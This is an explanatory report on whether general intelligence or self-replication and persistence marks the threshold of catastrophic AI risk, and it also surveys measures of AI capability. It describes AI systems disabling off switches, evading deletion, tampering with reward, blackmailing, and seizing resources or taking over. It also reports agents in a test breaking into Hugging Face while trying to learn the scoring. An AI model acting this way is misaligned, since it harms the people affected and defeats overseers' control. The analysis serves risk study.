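# Which AI capabilities mark the threshold of catastrophic risk: general intelligence, or self-improvement and persistence?

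## What is a threshold of catastrophic risk, and what are the two views?

Researchers who think AI could one day do catastrophic harm disagree about which ability would make it that dangerous. Some expect the danger to begin with general intelligence, when AI surpasses humans at most kinds of cognitive work, because people could then no longer count on outwitting or correcting it. Others expect it to begin when AI systems can copy themselves, adapt and survive attempts to remove them, which a system might manage while still less intelligent than a person. This report calls these the "superiority view" and the "evolvability view".

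*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, traces the old worry that machines might escape human control to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The evolvability view reached a wide scientific audience on April 20, 2026, when two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published a paper in the journal PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a critical reply, quotes their main claim that a certain level of complexity in evolvable AI "may be a more critical milestone" than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues call AGI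 "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity".

The paper's milestone is the level of complexity from which evolution could produce still more complexity. A program that only made identical copies of itself would not reach it, however many copies it made. The paper proposes that evolvability, rather than AGI, "may" be the threshold, but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

### What counts as catastrophic

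*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over society, or extinction. Writers differ widely on how severe the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and counts existential risk as one kind of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of recoverable harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. It reserves the word "existential" for harm from which humanity could not recover.

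Lawmakers have set a far lower threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Assembly adds that the harm must arise from a single incident. One explosion at a chemical plant could cause that much harm. So a developer who reports a catastrophic risk under this definition is making a much weaker claim than a philosopher who uses the term for a threat to civilization.

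The meaning of "loss of control" varies in the same way. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the phrase once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Bengio and colleagues use it only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A misbehaving system that its operators switch off after an hour could fit the looser definition without being a catastrophe.

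### Three meanings of "marks the threshold"

A *capability threshold* is a level of some ability at which someone judges that the risk changes enough to call for different precautions. It serves as a proxy for the risk itself, which is harder to measure. Chin classes dangerous capabilities as hazards, a safety engineering term for potential sources of harm, and points out that the same biological skill can be used for medical research or to make a weapon. Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not mean that harm has happened or that it will.

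When someone says that an ability marks the threshold of catastrophic risk, they may mean any of these:

1. *It is sufficient.* Once AI has this ability, catastrophe follows, or at least becomes likely, without any further ability.
2. *It is necessary.* Catastrophe cannot happen until AI has this ability, though AI might have it and do no great harm.
3. *It is the point by which precautions must be in place.* Waiting any longer would be reckless, even if nobody knows whether the ability is sufficient or necessary.

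Suppose a model learns to copy itself onto rented servers but is otherwise no more able than a competent office assistant. Ana says it has crossed the threshold, meaning that nobody should release such a model before there is a way to find and delete the copies. Ben says it has not, meaning that ten thousand copies could not bring down a society. They agree about everything the model can do, and each could accept what the other means, because Ana uses "threshold" for the point where precautions become necessary and Ben uses it for the point where a model's abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe.

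The published debate mixes these meanings too. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue mostly for precautions. They write that with stakes this high, people should not wait until the danger is plainly imminent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, comes close to claiming that efficient self-replication is sufficient for catastrophic risk. It states that the risk needs no further special circumstance, because an efficiently self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. Boudry accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He thinks a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild is probably right, but that their escape would not end the world.

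Uuk and colleagues collected eight properties that existing accounts treat as necessary for loss of control. Autonomous replication is one. Agency is another, and they take it to include generality, the breadth of what a system can do. If replication and generality are both necessary, then neither is sufficient alone, and it is a mistake to argue over which one marks the threshold. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich likewise combine the two abilities, warning that *superintelligent* AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision.

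### Models, agents and the abilities in dispute

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Most of what it can do comes from its *weights*, numbers that set the strength of its internal connections and that training repeatedly adjusts. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the code to run it and enough hardware can run the model. This is why copying matters so much in this debate. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and a model released this way is called an *open-weight model*.

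An *agent* is a model connected to tools and software that let it take many steps toward a goal. It can create files, use websites or hand tasks to other agents. For example, an agent can rent a server, while a model without tools can only write a plan for renting one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as acting with little to no human oversight.

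*General capability* is competence across most kinds of cognitive work, as opposed to skill in one field. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. Definitions of AGI differ on how much general capability it requires. The Hungarian institute defines AGI as matching or surpassing humans on *all* cognitive tasks, while Bengio and colleagues allow "all or almost all". Under the stricter definition, a system with one persistent weakness, such as in reasoning about physical space, would still not be AGI years after it had overtaken people at nearly everything else. *Superintelligence* is a higher level, at which AI greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work.

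*Self-replication* means making a separate running copy of a system, able to do what the original does, without human help. This requires copying the weights, finding hardware to run them on, and usually having access to an account that can be charged for the hardware. *Persistence* means continuing to run, or to be copied, over time, including when people try to remove the system. Evaluators often test for a wider set of abilities called *autonomous replication and adaptation*: gaining resources, making copies, avoiding shutdown and adjusting to new obstacles. A system could replicate without persisting if its operators deleted every copy within a day, or persist without replicating if its owners chose to keep it running.

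### What natural selection requires

Evolution by natural selection requires three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), their offspring tend to share those differences (inheritance), and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differences in reproduction). Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, based an earlier warning, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), on the same conditions, which he called variation, retention and differential fitness.

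The conditions do not include genes, cells or intelligence. *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a paper about Darwinian processes in neural activity, makes the general point that a process that sustains replication, hereditary variation and selection can run on any material.

An invented case shows how little it takes. Imagine 1,000 agents that copy themselves, each with a file of working notes that it hands on to its copies. In half of them the notes recommend cheap servers, and in the other half expensive ones. The thrifty agents can afford more copies, so their number doubles every month, while the number of spendthrifts grows by half. Each month the ratio of thrifty to spendthrift agents rises by a factor of 2/1.5, or 4/3. After ten months it stands at (4/3)<sup>10</sup>, about 18 to 1, and the thrifty agents make up 95 percent of the population. Nobody planned this, and no agent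 needed to understand it. (By itself it is also harmless. Selection for thrift is not selection for killing anyone.)

A *selection pressure* is a feature of the environment that makes some variants survive or multiply more than others; here it is the price of servers. People can also supply the pressure. Selection is *human-directed* when people set the criteria and control the copying, as dog breeders do. Müller and colleagues call this a "breeder" scenario. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection is *open*, meaning that it arises from the environment without human control of copying. All three conditions can hold in either scenario, so AI can be "evolving" whether or not people have lost control of it.

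### What a system can do and what it will do

Researchers distinguish an AI system's *capability*, what it can do, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do when it has the chance. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would all have to be present for humans to lose control of AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity. On this account, no capability is sufficient on its own. Anyone who calls one sufficient must be assuming that the other two factors will also be present, and it is fair to ask for reasons to believe that.

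One common answer for the propensity is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues call alignment with the developer sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and good enough safety measures might still contain a misaligned one. The harmful intent can also come from people who build or instruct a system to escape oversight.

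The two views give different reasons why a system might resist shutdown or evade deletion. Proponents of the superiority view usually expect a very capable system with misaligned goals to resist shutdown, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Proponents of the evolvability view don't need that reasoning. If variants that happen to evade deletion leave more copies, evasion becomes common, whatever goals the first system had. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts only the evolutionary argument. He thinks a system could be enormously capable and have no drives of its own, but he grants that natural selection in the wild could produce them, given enough generations.

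### Self-improvement belongs to both views

Self-improvement does not fit neatly on either side of the contrast between intelligence and reproduction, because both views make use of it. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round better or faster. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* traces the idea to Good's hypothesis of an "intelligence explosion". In the superiority view, the loop matters because it might take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps quickly. This view is concerned with how fast AI's ability rises and what level it reaches.

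In the evolvability view, self-improvement is a means of adaptation. Müller and colleagues list self-improving learning rules among the developments that push AI toward open-ended evolution. This is because, according to the Hungarian institute's account, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, while living things have to wait for useful mutations. The improvements need not be large or general. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent might get better at keeping its server paid for without improving at unrelated tasks such as physics.

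The same finding can therefore affect the two views differently. If self-improvement leveled off below human ability, it would no longer lead to superintelligence, but the evolutionary worry would remain as long as copies inherited the small improvements and lasted longer because of them.

### What turns on the answer

The most immediate consequence is for testing. Someone who locates the threshold at general superiority will want to know how AI compares with experts across many fields, and how much of AI research it can do unaided. Rana and Singh want evaluators to move from the question "How capable is this model?" to "Can this system become a lineage?" They would examine five things:

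- whether the system can create new running instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions;
- whether it has ways of varying them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
- what selection pressures act on it, from benchmark scores to the evasion of filters;
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computing, robots and the like.

A highly intelligent model that answers questions in a sealed laboratory would score low on most of that list and so pose little evolutionary risk, while a mediocre agent with a budget and a persistent memory might need close attention.

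The two camps would therefore watch different systems. Those who hold the superiority view would focus on the few developers that train the most capable models. On the evolvability view, that focus is too narrow, because Müller and colleagues stress that anyone can cheaply copy and modify open-weight models, and that many different users then shape which versions spread. On this view, what people have connected a model to also matters more than which model it is.

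Researchers also disagree about when to act. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the harm done by holding a technology back, and he cites the deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. Even without that dispute, it would be hard to agree on when to act. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well, so evaluators who had agreed on a threshold could still miss a system crossing it.

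## Why might catastrophic risk begin when AI surpasses humans in general?

The superiority view starts from a comparison with gorillas, which are far stronger than people but now depend mostly on human decisions for their survival. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes human dominance to a few abilities that other animals' brains lack. He argues that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on them in much the same way.

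In a 1951 text that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. The British mathematician Good (1965) developed this expectation into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* leaves this condition out of its quotation, but an extract on the technology site Gizmodo includes it. Good still favored building the machine,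 and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew the opposite conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On one page of its online supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they predict that AI will probably gain whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, that it will at some point surpass humans, and that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own. Combined with Bostrom's reasoning, the argument runs like this:

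1. Humans control other species through intelligence, not strength.
2. AI could become better than people at planning, science, persuasion and strategy, the abilities people would need in order to resist it.
3. Its goals may differ from ours.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation and gains resources, which would bring it into conflict with people.
5. So once AI is superior across the board, people can no longer count on controlling it.

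Premises 1 and 2 are about power, and premises 3 and 4 are about motive. The conclusion doesn't follow without a motive, because a vastly superior system that accepted every correction would be no threat. The argument is meant to show only that these conditions are sufficient for catastrophic risk, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by a system much less able than a person.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions how much intelligence benefits a species. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This barely weakens premise 1, because the possibility that humans may be gone in a million years doesn't help gorillas now. Klotz also broadens the conclusion. He suspects that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to its own species,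 and he expects even a well-aligned AGI to inherit the problem.

### Why its goals might differ from ours

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or want good things. Under his *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a system could be highly intelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He adds that even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a system might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

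Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why training might improve the planning without fixing the goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering toward an outcome. Developers can score predictions against reality, and there is only one reality, so good predictors end up agreeing. Steering has no comparable standard that would lead skilled agents to pursue the same outcome, so two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war.

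Still, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not tell us how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Arguing that an AI's goals probably will differ from ours, and not just that they could, requires a claim about how AI acquires goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make one in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They argue that developers act more like natural selection than like engineers, because they keep whatever produces the behavior they want without knowing what inside the system produces it. Evolution gave people taste buds that led our ancestors to nourishing food but now lead us to junk food. Similarly, a model rewarded for pleasing answers might end up pursuing something that merely coincided with pleasing answers during training.

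That is a reason for worry, but it doesn't show that a mismatch is likely. Developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas natural selection involved no such checking or correction when people began to prefer doughnuts. How much this helps depends on whether the developers' tests would reveal the mismatch.

### Why most goals favor staying in operation

Premise 4 is called *instrumental convergence* because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means, or instruments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. His slogan, which Yudkowsky and Soares repeat in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Even without a fear of death, the robot would get out of the way of a truck if it worked out that being hit would stop it from delivering the coffee.

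The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose the robot delivers the coffee nine times out of ten if nobody interferes, and there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If it can disable the switch without hurting its chances in some other way, the figure rises to 90 percent, so a robot that chooses the action most likely to get the coffee delivered will disable the switch. The same holds if the goal is curing a disease or computing digits of pi, because being switched off would prevent the robot from doing those too.

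But this calculation assumes that the robot cares only about coffee. If its goals also counted tampering with the switch as a bigger loss than an 18-point drop in the chance of coffee, it would leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons might outweigh it.

Bostrom extends the reasoning to acquiring resources, improving technology, becoming more intelligent, and keeping one's goals unchanged. A modest goal does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't set back anything else it cared about. People could threaten the agent's project, and they are made of matter that it could use for something else.

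Bostrom points out that software can copy itself exactly, so an advanced agent might care little about any one running instance as long as something with the same goals carried on. Such an agent could accept shutdown if it had left a copy elsewhere. On the superiority view, then, self-replication is another plan that a clever enough system would think of.

Bostrom also sets limits that popular versions of the argument often leave out. An agent that can't gather resources easily may find the effort not worth it. Competitors of similar power may already have taken what it wants, and he concedes that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change an agent's reasons. His argument applies most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. An AI only slightly better than people would have billions of human rivals, and probably other AIs too, so the same reasoning gives weaker grounds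 for expecting it to attempt a takeover.

None of this requires the system to have evolved. Bostrom contrasts AI with an alien, which would have evolved, so we could reasonably expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of those things, and would protect itself only because doing so served some other goal. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Boudry's essay *The Selfish Machine*, reassures people that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. LeCun may be right about the instinct, but the coffee robot would protect itself without one.

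### Why breadth matters, and whether a system could buy the skill it lacks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers or drive to a store for milk. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go two decades later, were more general because they could also master chess and Atari games, though they still could not drive to the store. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a system's generality by how much it can learn, regardless of what it already knows.

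On the superiority view, breadth matters because escaping human control would involve many different tasks, and people could stop a system at any task it did badly. Suppose an escape required breaking into computers, earning money, persuading people, planning over months and running physical machinery. Suppose also that a system had a 95 percent chance of success at each of the first four and a 5 percent chance with machinery, and that these chances were independent. It would succeed at all five about 4 percent of the time. Making it perfect at the first four would raise that only to 5 percent, while raising its chance with machinery to 95 percent would bring it to 77 percent. If real skills combine like this, AI could improve for years without becoming much more dangerous, then become much more dangerous when it improved at its last weak skill.

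However, the system might not have to close the gap itself. It could hire an engineer, use another AI model, or trick an employee into doing the work, much as dictators rely on pilots to fly their fighter jets. If this help got the machinery running 70 percent of the time, the chance of success would be 57 percent, even though the system's own abilities had not changed. Bostrom notes more generally that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own.

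Even an AI weakness that nobody has fixed may not help people, because they can use it only if they find it and force the AI into situations where it matters. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post about the leading chess program, describes drawn positions that Stockfish rates as winning because it has more pieces. Thousands of contributors have worked on the program without fixing this, yet Stockfish still easily beats every human player.

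"Better than humans at everything" is therefore too strict a threshold, even on the superiority view's own terms, because a system could become dangerous earlier if it is good enough at getting help. Getting help also takes skill, because the system has to notice what it lacks, pay for it, judge the quality of the work, and find helpers who won't report it. Each of these steps gives people another chance to intervene, for example by monitoring what AI agents buy and whom they pay.

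Greater intelligence also might not be enough for an AI to win a conflict with people, who would start with most of the world's money, factories and weapons. In chess, an amateur who starts a queen ahead can beat an engine that would easily win on equal terms. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in areas such as politics and markets, because the information needed to predict them often does not exist. That should rule out an all-knowing AI, but not one that consistently guesses a little better than its opponents, as good poker players do without knowing the next card. Nobody knows how large an advantage in intelligence an AI would need to make up for starting with so few resources.

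### The objection from chess

Chess programs have become much stronger since Deep Blue but no harder to control, and anyone can still close one in the middle of a game. Their "goals" fit Boudry's description of programmed goals as narrow targets that are tied to a context and involve no desire for self-preservation. If superhuman ability made machines resist their owners, one might expect to have seen some sign of it in chess programs.

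The reply is that a chess program does not plan in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Stockfish as steering chessboards better than any human can, whatever the opponent tries, short of turning it off. Stockfish can't plan against being turned off because it searches only through chess moves, and unplugging the computer is not one. Making the program stronger only makes it better at finding moves. The coffee robot was different because it could reason about trucks and switches.

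This answers the objection, but it also means that no level of ability is dangerous on its own. What a system can reason about and act on matters as much as how well it does so. In this respect, a language model connected to a browser and a bank account is closer to the coffee robot than to Stockfish, even if it plays chess badly.

### Do goals have to come from selection?

Heylighen argues against both premises 3 and 4. He says living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has removed those that did it badly. The survivors have internal mechanisms that stand in for selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He argues that AI has no such mechanisms and does nothing to keep itself running if the power fails. Its goals come from its users, and the market selects it for usefulness,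 which favors flattery and obedience over a wish to dominate. Boudry makes a similar argument and quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that a superintelligent AI would only "sit there waiting for some input from us."

But people do give AI systems input, and once an agent has a long task, staying in operation and gaining access to resources help it finish, even if it was idle before and will be idle again afterward. In an example from Heylighen's paper, an AI trying to help a user who is about to lose a job might dig up damaging information and blackmail the boss. He thinks guardrails, meaning training that makes a model reject unethical steps, can prevent this, and he may be right. Even so, the blackmail would be a harmful means to a harmless goal, chosen by a system with no evolved drives.

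Something similar happened outside thought experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-in is evidence that agents will take drastic and unauthorized steps toward an assigned goal, but not that they have a drive to survive, so it doesn't contradict Heylighen's position on that narrower point.

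Heylighen's second argument concerns computation. A chess game offers about 30 moves at each of some 60 turns, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, and no agent could list every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to meteorites, let alone work out how to remove them all. A mind therefore needs some sense of what is relevant before it reasons, and language models get theirs from human writing, which carries human values. Heylighen says a model asked to maximize paperclip production would have zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material.

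The superiority view doesn't require an agent that calculates the consequences of every possible act, and he is probably right that nobody will build one. People can't do that either, yet they look both ways before crossing the road and save money for purposes they haven't thought of yet. "Stay in operation" and "get more resources" are similar rough rules for a mind that can't calculate everything. The point about inherited values is stronger, because a model that learned human decency along with human knowledge might reject the harmful plans that premise 4 predicts. But human writing also contains plenty of fraud and conquest, and developers now train agents to complete tasks as well as to continue text. That training could favor what succeeds over what is decent when the two conflict.

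Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence would end up inert. For example, suppose a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle scores 100 points minus one for each move. If the shortest solution takes two moves, the best possible score is 98. But a program able to rewrite its own scoring rule could set the score to infinity and stop moving blocks. Menezes concludes that only an AI that had evolved would keep trying to persist.

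Bostrom's paper suggests the reply that an agent would judge the new rule by its current goals. If it wants the blocks in order, it gains nothing from a rule that ignores them. Even if it wants only a high score, it has a reason to stop people from resetting the score, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that builds safeguards around its reward button. Menezes himself accepts that the usual dangers would apply to any designed system that is cleverer than people but can't yet break the protections on its scoring rule. Stronger protections would prolong that dangerous period.

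### Is human level an arbitrary line?

Müller and colleagues consider AGI an arbitrary threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. Human and chimpanzee brains are quite similar, they say, yet chimpanzees don't write at all, not even bad science papers. At some point after the lineages split, our ancestors crossed a line that made civilization possible. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't attached to the label "human-level", but they want some name for whatever lies beyond that line.

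The comparison with chimpanzees is at least as good evidence for a threshold in passing on and accumulating knowledge as for a threshold in individual intelligence. Klotz dates *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago and signs of symbolic thought to around 77,000 years ago. Moon rockets are less than a century old. In between, the largest growth was in the number of people and in the knowledge each generation passed to the next. That kind of inheritance is central to the evolvability view.

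A better reason to set the threshold at the human level is that humans would have to stop the AI. But the AI would face governments, companies and armies with AI tools of their own. Good's machine surpasses any individual, but that may not be enough to overcome these institutions together unless it also ran in great numbers or worked very fast. On this reading, the threshold lies somewhere above AGI and rises as human institutions and their tools improve. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't offer a way to quantify it, so a developer who wanted to write this threshold into a safety rule would have to choose a more measurable proxy.

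## Has AI surpassed humans in general capability, and has the danger risen with it?

In late 2026 the best AI systems can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not, but they still do some ordinary office tasks worse than a competent employee. Whether AI has surpassed humans in general capability depends on how one weighs these strengths and weaknesses, and researchers have not agreed on a method. The danger has risen, most clearly in computer hacking, where AI became a serious hazard without surpassing people at everything.

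### How researchers measure general capability

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", an influential scheme that grades AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). AI systems in 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent.

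The problem is the phrase "most tasks". In an office with 100 kinds of task, system A might outperform 99 percent of skilled adults at 60 of them and be hopeless at the other 40, while system B outperforms 55 percent of skilled adults at all 100. If "most" means more than half, A is a Virtuoso and B is only Competent, although B is the one you could leave in charge of the office. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of breadth instead. Later papers also disagree about which grade Morris and colleagues gave to existing systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports it as "Competent" *narrow* AI, which is not a level of AGI.

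A second approach scores AI on abilities that psychologists test in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It awards up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, taken from a psychological theory based on a century of human test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

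Because each ability stops at 10 points, brilliance at one can't make up for a gap in another. GPT-5 already had all the points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that settled famous open problems would gain nothing there. An ordinary average can still hide a serious weakness, though. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the scores with a family of averages. One raises each ability's score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest abilities count:

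- With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent.
- With *p* = ½ it scores 49 percent.
- As *p* approaches 0, its score falls to zero, because one of its abilities is at zero.

GPT-5's score, averaged over a range of powers, is roughly 24 percent. The rationale for this averaging is that a severe deficit in one mental ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning.

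That may be less true of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities without letting a system work around a weakness, but a system that works around its weakness may be just as dangerous. For example, an agent that can't form memories can keep notes in a file. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted. For a theory of catastrophic risk, it matters a great deal whether a system can carry on without being asked.

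The research group Epoch AI combines many existing tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models A and B take one test, and models B and C take a harder one, Epoch can use B's results on both to estimate how A compares with C. The index is good for tracking progress, but its scores are not percentages, and no point on the scale marks human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, argues more broadly that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

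Tests of paid work compare AI with humans directly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. It used 240 projects from 23 fields. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on work done by Epoch's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards that Epoch applies to employees.

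### One system, several verdicts

GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the test of ten abilities but managed only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. Even the best agent of October 2025 managed just 2.5 percent. About 46 percent of the agents' failures were work below a professional standard, and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed files. The two results don't contradict each other, because the test compares AI with a well-educated adult, while the projects compare it with professionals. A well-educated adult might fail many of the projects too, since few people can do both architecture and animation.

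The same thing happens with Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. On that day the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether it was AGI, by which he meant AI that equals the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. The table sets his verdict beside its other results, including two scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*, and the follow-up test of office work by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

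| Measure | What it compares the model with | Result for Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Other AI models | 174, a record (Bogaart and colleagues) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions from many disciplines | 74.2 percent, with tools (Anthropic) |
| Remote Labor Index | Professional freelancers | As good or better on 41.3 percent of projects (Anthropic) |
| Epoch's work tasks | Epoch's own employees | Below the standard for employees (Hong) |
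| Mollick's definition | Most human experts, on computer tasks | "Almost" AGI (Mollick) |

All of these numbers have risen fast. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. The best result on the Remote Labor Index increased more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Much of that increase came at the end, since the leading models of October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both score only about 21 percent in Anthropic's table.

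The same step looks much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 174 to 169. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Yet the success rate on freelance work nearly doubled. Finishing a project requires many steps to go right, so a model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can finish far more projects. A small gain in general capability could therefore bring a large gain in what a system can complete on its own, and a steady rise in index scores may give little warning of it.

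### Superhuman in places

AI has surpassed people furthest in mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces in atomic nuclei. The written version is 1,147 pages long. Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. They also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

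But skill in mathematics is a poor guide even to skill in programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and biology. They ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

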